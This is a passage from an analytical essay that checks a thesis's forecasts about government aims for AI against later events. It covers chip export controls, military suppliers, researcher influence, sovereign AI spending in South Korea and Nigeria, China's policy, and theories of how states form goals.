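| Firms will divide over military work | They divided, but most of the famous ones became suppliers | Half right |
| Researchers will lose influence | They lost influence over military contracts but could still put pressure on their employers | Partly right |

The forecasts mostly test Leung's account of how power shifts, not her assumption that goals stay constant. Anyone who expected the United States to compete with China could have predicted export controls without her model.

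### Export controls

The export control forecast was the easiest of the three, because the Commerce Department had already announced in November 2018 that it was considering controls on a long list of AI technologies. Its first AI software rule after that announcement, in January 2020, covered only a narrow type of program for analysing satellite and aerial images. Much broader controls on chips came in October 2022.

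Leung expected controls on AI software to have limited effect, as encryption controls had, because people can copy code so easily. The government seems to have drawn a similar lesson and controlled hardware first. Chips are much harder to copy than programs, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Her "Low" security rating for microprocessors was already doubtful in 2019, since the Commerce Department's 2018 list, which her thesis cites, included AI chips.

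Officials later tried to control models as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted exports of the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration dropped it in May before companies had to comply. The June 2026 order against Anthropic covered even the company's own foreign staff. In biotechnology, the government had also treated access by foreign researchers as a kind of export after 2001.

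Trump's decisions to let Nvidia sell some restricted chips to China show that controls can also loosen as a technology matures, but the decisions don't refute the forecast.

### Who supplied the Pentagon?

Leung expected AI firms to split into those willing to work with the armed forces and those unwilling. She thought the willing ones would mostly be less visible companies with a record of defence work, such as BAE Systems, Booz Allen Hamilton and Raytheon. Early evidence supported her. Anduril and Palantir, which both wanted military work, became involved in Project Maven after Google left it.

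By 2026, however, the Pentagon's suppliers included OpenAI and Google, both highly visible companies. Even Anthropic objected to only two uses, so the companies disagreed more about terms than about whether to do military work at all.

Leung should have been more cautious, because the examples she used to argue that researchers would lose influence also suggest that being well known doesn't stop a company from working with the government. Amazon and Microsoft were both famous consumer companies, but in 2018 Amazon kept selling facial recognition to government customers despite protests from its staff, and Microsoft kept its contracts with the immigration authorities.

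Few companies could build a frontier model, and she may also have underestimated how much this would limit the Pentagon's choice. The armed forces had to deal with the companies that led the consumer market, which had a lot of money at stake in staying on good terms with Washington.

### Have AI researchers lost influence?

The answer depends on who counts as a researcher. Leung's definition includes only those at universities and non-profit institutions, and they have clearly lost ground to companies. Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Universities can still study models and criticise the companies, but they can rarely afford to build competing models.

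Her forecast, though, was mainly about researchers employed by firms, and on military work it has held up well. Google's staff succeeded over Project Maven but later couldn't prevent the company from withdrawing its pledge on weapons. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Staff from OpenAI and Google who supported Anthropic in court didn't stop their own employers from supplying the Pentagon.

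There are exceptions. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some of its services after a newspaper reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. Employees had been protesting for months, and Microsoft had dismissed some of the protesters, but the newspaper report probably mattered more than the protests.

Employees have had much more power when they were ready to leave together. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. But they were supporting an executive against a board whose legal duty was to a non-profit mission. Many also held shares that were about to become very valuable, and staff unite more easily when their principles and financial interests agree.

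The petition by more than 1,200 employees for an international slowdown of AI will be a better test, because a slowdown could cost the signatories money. The petition has not yet led to a binding agreement.

Leung argued that the decline happens because mature industries depend less on basic research and companies control the money. The opposite happened for a while in AI, where top researchers became so scarce that companies competed for them with pay packages reportedly worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This gave individual researchers a lot of bargaining power, which they mostly used to get better pay and more computing power. If AI agents take over much of the research, companies will have less reason to fear losing staff, and the decline Leung predicted could come quickly.

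## Do all governments want these three things, and only these?

Leung tested her three goals only on American cases, and the United States is unusual. It has most of the leading AI companies, so its government rarely has to worry that foreigners will refuse to sell it a model. Other governments also talk about independence from foreign suppliers, political control at home, prestige, and rights or fairness.

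Some of these other goals are mostly means to the original three. A government might, for example, want its own AI industry only for the profits. Cases where a government gave up money, military strength or safety to get something else are better evidence of a separate goal. "Security" can usually be defined broadly enough to cover such a case, but the three goals would then fit anything a government did.

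### Independence from foreign suppliers

Governments want independence largely as insurance, because a country that buys its AI abroad could lose access to it in a trade dispute. This is Ding and Dafoe's argument about dependency, and it fits Leung's goals reasonably well.

Insurance is only worth buying up to a certain price. If losing foreign AI for a year would cost a country $10 billion, and the chance of this happening is 5% a year, a domestic substitute that removed the whole risk would be worth $500 million a year. A government that knowingly paid $2 billion a year for it, expecting no other benefit, would want independence for its own sake. In practice nobody knows the chance, and the 18 days without Fable presumably led some governments to raise their estimates.

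China gave up computing power when its internet regulator told companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips, even though many wanted them. But Huawei gained customers, which may make China richer and safer later, and Chinese officials had said they feared hidden "backdoors" in the chips. So the government may still have been pursuing the usual goals.

In 2024, a French government commission gave a broader reason for independence, warning that dependence limits the country's ability to make choices that fit its own values and interests (quoted in Srivastava and Bullock, 2024, *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*). A government could hold this view even if its supplier were cheap and perfectly reliable, so Leung's three goals don't fully explain why governments want independence.

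### Political control at home

ChatGPT does not operate in China. Chatham House, a British think tank, links this to worries that what foreign models tell people could undermine public order and the stability of the regime. Leung's third goal covers harm to the public or the state. A student who asks a chatbot about the Tiananmen killings of 1989 harms neither, unless "the state" means the Communist Party's hold on power. The Party does use the word "security" that way, but keeping itself in power is a different aim from protecting citizens from accidents.

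During the protests of January 2011, Egypt's government put political control ahead of economic gains. It cut off nearly all access to the internet, about as general-purpose a technology as there is, for five days to make it harder for protesters to organise. The OECD put the direct cost at $90 million or more, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned nine days after service returned.

Democracies also care what foreign models tell their citizens. GPT-4 described the ownership of Dokdo, islands that South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed. According to *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026), this conflicted with the South Korean government's position and encouraged efforts to build Korean models. A government that wants models to reflect its position on a territorial dispute is not mainly seeking economic gains.

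### Prestige

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, a supersonic airliner. The cost rose to several times the original estimate. A new British government wanted to cancel the project in 1964 but found that the treaty had no exit clause. Only 14 aircraft entered commercial service, all with the two national airlines, and taxpayers never recovered the development cost. Prestige helps to explain why both governments carried on long after the commercial case had collapsed, though ministers also wanted to protect jobs and Britain hoped to join the Common Market.

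Prestige can also serve other goals, and for John F. Kennedy it was largely a means to security. He told the head of NASA in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space". He wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, partly to impress countries that had not chosen a side in the Cold War.

AI programmes may have a similar purpose. Yew and colleagues describe Canada's public spending on computing power as partly a signal that the country is a technological peer of others. It is hard to tell how much of the spending is meant as a signal, because the same computers are also useful to researchers.

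### Rights and fairness

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, including most systems that read employees' emotions at work. It also restricts live facial recognition by the police, which could mean they catch fewer criminals. The ban on reading emotions prevents a harm, but that harm is unlike Leung's examples of security risk.

European legislators accepted some economic risk as well. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of AI start-ups in which half expected the Act to slow innovation in the EU, and 16% were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad. These were predictions by companies that had reason to oppose the law, so they don't show its actual economic effects.

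The commitment to rights has limits. The Act does not apply to military or national-security uses, so where rights would have conflicted most directly with Leung's military goal, legislators put that goal first. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses by up to 16 months, mainly to help businesses. *Technology as Statecraft* (Hu, Zhang and Galligan, 2025) reports that regulators in several places have become less strict since 2024 in favour of innovation.

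Governments occasionally put fair distribution first, too. In May 2021 the Biden administration supported waiving patents on Covid vaccines so that poorer countries could make them, against the wishes of American companies that led the field. Germany, home of BioNTech, opposed the waiver. But wider vaccination would also have protected Americans from new variants, and the deal countries reached in 2022 was so narrow that the companies lost little. The case shows that fairness can influence policy, but it doesn't show that a government will give up much for it.

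### What governments write in their AI strategies

Individual cases can't show how common each aim is, so several researchers have counted how many national AI strategies mention each one. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) looked for strategies from 205 countries and found that 95 had published one by the end of 2025. They left out those that were not public or not in English, read the remaining 74 strategies, including some updates, and recorded which aims each one mentioned.

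| Aim | Strategies that mention it (of 74) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Build national capacity | 61 | 82% |
| Become a leader in AI | 59 | 80% |
| Human rights | 23 | 31% |
| National security | 15 | 20% |

Nearly all the strategies (71) proposed to support research, and 68 endorsed the ethical use of AI.

The table's low count for national security is weak evidence that governments don't want military value. More governments mention human rights than national security, which at face value counts against Leung's account, but Faveri and Bhasin counted only documents that deal with AI across a whole country. That rule excluded Canada's separate AI strategy for its armed forces, for example, and Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that security aims may appear elsewhere.

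A smaller study, *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025), got a very different figure. It found economic competitiveness in 95% of strategies and national security in 45%. It gives its sample size only as "15-20" strategies, which makes the result hard to check.

A study's categories affect its findings as much as its sample does. Brookings' *Analyzing artificial intelligence plans in 34 countries* sorted aims under research, data, ethics, governance and public services. Research and access to data ranked highest, but defence had no category and so could not be ranked. *The state's role in governing artificial intelligence* (2023) combined close reading with topic modelling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It sorted strategies by whether the government meant to develop AI, control it or promote it, but these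 categories describe a government's methods more than its goals.

Economic aims were very common in both studies that counted them. The evidence on military aims is much poorer, and counting public strategies is probably the wrong way to look for them.

### Why stated aims can mislead

Governments write AI strategies partly for investors, voters and allies, so they have strong reason to announce new university places and little reason to announce new ways of spying. They can also state an ambition without spending anything on it. At least 59 strategies aim for leadership in AI, some only within a region, and those that aim to lead the world can't all succeed. Faveri and Bhasin's method gives an aim the same mark whether it fills a chapter or a sentence, but a finance ministry has to choose which aims to fund.

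The choice of document can also change the answer. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* classes the United States as growth-oriented from its 2025 AI Action Plan, but notes that its March 2026 legislative recommendations would put it in a different group. Both documents are official but have different purposes.

Budgets are better evidence, but governments hide some military spending, and a budget line for a data centre may not show whether it will serve a hospital or an intelligence agency. A government's actions are most informative when they are economically costly, as with Egypt's internet shutdown or the restrictions on Nvidia's chips in China, though observers still have to guess the motive.

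### China's AI policy, then and now

Ding (2022), in *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, argued that China's AI policy differed from the drive for self-sufficiency that foreign analysts often see in Chinese technology policy, which relies on a few national champions and has the military as an important customer. Ding's reason was that a general-purpose technology needs contact with many industries.

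On self-sufficiency, he pointed to the government's support for open-source software, which depends on developers around the world. In a 2021 survey of Chinese computer-vision specialists, over 70% used PyTorch, a software framework that began at Facebook, and only 6.5% had used any Chinese framework. On national champions, the science ministry's "national team" for AI grew from four companies in 2017 to fifteen in 2019, and its members competed in one another's assigned fields. On the military, he found that private companies had driven most of the progress by selling to civilians.

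Ding warned in December 2022, just after the United States imposed its export controls, that other trends might come to outweigh these, and for chips they have. In 2024 China set up a third state semiconductor fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in 2025 Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in AI. Huawei now looks very much like a national champion.

His account has held up better for models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, not the national team, and Chinese companies compete fiercely and release many models openly. The "AI Plus" targets are about adoption, and Chatham House thinks China prioritizes spreading everyday AI over reaching the most advanced kind. The draft export controls of October 2026 are only a partial step away from openness.

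The military evidence is mixed. The army has bought from newer civilian vendors under military-civil fusion, but these purchases show that the army uses commercial AI, not that it creates it.

China therefore pursues all three of Leung's goals, with different methods for chips and for models. The clearest addition to these goals is political control. Chinese companies must satisfy the censors before offering a chatbot to the public, even if this makes the chatbot less useful.

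### What a buyer wants

For a country without frontier AI firms, the economic goal is mostly the productivity it gains from AI minus what it pays foreign suppliers. If AI adds $1.5 billion a year to its economy and foreign suppliers charge $300 million, the country keeps $1.2 billion. Doubling the price would cut that to $900 million, so such a country wants cheap AI and many sellers.

Security also means something different to a buyer, which wants to keep its access and know who can read its data. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data from American companies even when the companies store it abroad. Chatham House reports that this worries allies too, and that a Canadian government paper warned in November 2025 about foreign legal claims on data stored in Canada.

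Governments call their response "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from a national language model to a data centre with local staff. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) examined what American companies sell under that name. By June 2026, Nvidia had helped set up "AI factories", ready-made data centres for AI, in 25 countries. Sovereign AI reportedly brought Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

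Some of these products do give buyers more control. A customer of Microsoft's sovereign cloud can keep its encryption keys elsewhere, so Microsoft can't read its data. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their European services. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that this promise would be unnecessary if American law no longer reached those services. Sovereign clouds also cost more and are harder to run. Their buyers are still dependent, though in a different and usually milder way.

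Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, thinks only the United States and China could realistically control every layer of AI, from chips to models, and that other countries can only choose among forms of "managed dependency". He considers this tolerable because openly released models have tended to catch up with the best ones within months, so a country can get good enough AI without building its own. That access depends on companies continuing to release their models, and many of the best open models are Chinese.

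*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a Chatham House paper (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson et al., 2026), suggests that a country could specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, share the work with other countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. The United Arab Emirates has largely aligned with the United States, which gives it chips and data centres but leaves it exposed if US policy changes.

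### South Korea

South Korea makes most of the world's advanced memory chips. Its government's 2027 budget proposal allots 21.3 trillion won (about $16 billion) to semiconductors, data centres and "physical AI" such as robots (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). That is 2.6% of the total budget of nearly 821 trillion won. The government says the spending is meant to counter low growth (Jun, 2026, *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget*).

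South Korea also plans to invest 4.7 trillion won in a frontier model that could compete with the best open Chinese models. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this, or 83%, would buy 10,000 chips from the American company Nvidia, and the rest would pay for training data. If the US government stopped sales, the chips would keep working, but South Korea could not easily replace them.

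The 4.7 trillion won is about 0.2% of the country's yearly output. Purely as insurance, spending that much would be worthwhile if it removed a 10% chance of losing 2% of a year's output. That is not absurd for a country so dependent on technology, provided the model is good enough to use in an emergency. Koreans also give other reasons. Chatham House reports that the government's lead strategist wants freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the US–China race, which is about autonomy more than insurance.

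### Nigeria

Nigeria's government has far less to spend. In April 2024 its technology ministry announced about $3.5 million in seed money for AI from local and foreign partners, roughly a thousandth of what South Korea plans to invest in one model. Nigeria's sum is less than two cents per person, compared with nearly $70 for South Korea's.

About 40% of Nigerians have no electricity at home, and many businesses run on generators, which limits the share of work for which firms can adopt AI. If AI could affect 20% of costs and cut them by 30%, the rough productivity formula gives a gain of 0.3% if firms used it for 5% of that work, and 1.5% if they used it for 25%. Nigeria might gain more from AI by spending on the power grid than by training a national model.

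Nigeria's strategy aims to reduce dependence on rented computing, yet it lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon among the stakeholders who helped to formulate it, according to *Sovereign AI is a Nvidia sales channel using development language* on ICTworks, an opinionated blog about technology and development. Kenya's government acknowledges in its policy that reliance on foreign companies and international organisations may limit the autonomy of local AI projects. ICTworks concludes that sovereign AI is mostly a way to sell chips to governments. That conclusion is too sweeping for South Korea, but it is a reasonable worry for a country that would have to buy nearly everything.

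### Does a state have goals at all?

Leung treats the state as a single actor with goals. Hu and colleagues object to accounts of technology policy that treat the state as a stable entity. They argue that even in China, software developers, online entrepreneurs and venture capitalists helped shape official policy on blockchain and then AI, while profiting from it.

There is also a logical difficulty, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Take three ministries that rank Leung's goals differently:

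| Ministry | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Economy | Military | Safety |
| Defence | Military | Safety | Economy |
| Interior | Safety | Economy | Military |

If the three ministries vote on two goals at a time, the economy beats the military, the military beats safety, and safety beats the economy, each time by two to one. The government therefore has no top priority, even though each ministry ranks the goals consistently. Its choice depends on which two goals the ministries vote on first, or on who can overrule the vote.

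Political scientists have explained policy as bargaining among agencies since at least 1971, when Graham Allison applied the idea to the Cuban missile crisis. This explains some contradictions well, such as the Pentagon calling Anthropic a danger while the National Security Agency reportedly used its model. But not every inconsistency comes from a dispute between agencies. In June 2025, South Korea started a national model project that aimed for 95% of the performance of the world's best models. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the country's science ministry was reconsidering the plan a year later. The same ministry now plans to run that project alongside the new frontier programme, which looks more like a change of mind.

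Company influence is another explanation. Srivastava and Bullock distinguish three forms: lobbying, the power that comes from a dominant market position, and the ability to shape what others want. Nvidia's promotion of sovereign AI is a good example of the third. Jensen Huang told an audience in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed its own sovereign AI, and the idea spread widely after Nvidia launched its sovereign AI programme the following February. The company defines sovereign AI as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks, so a country can meet the definition while buying all its chips from Nvidia.

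This helps to explain why countries as different as Ecuador and Armenia bought much the same product within a few years, but not why they were receptive. China was already claiming sovereignty over its part of the internet in 2010, long before Nvidia had anything to gain from the term. Company influence is also a poor explanation for decisions that hurt companies on every side, such as China's ban on Nvidia's chips, which Nvidia and many of the buyers opposed.

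The three explanations lead to different predictions. If the state has a goal, policy should survive a change of minister and respond mainly to events abroad. If agencies bargain, policy should change when a decision moves from one agency to another. If companies are in charge, policy should follow their commercial interests. American chip controls have outlasted a change of president, which suggests a lasting goal, but the H20 decision came after Huang lobbied Donald Trump in person, a sign of company influence. American satellite policy fits bargaining best, since licensing became much slower after Congress moved it from Commerce to State. But Congress moved it because it believed China had learned something useful about missiles, which also fits a security goal.
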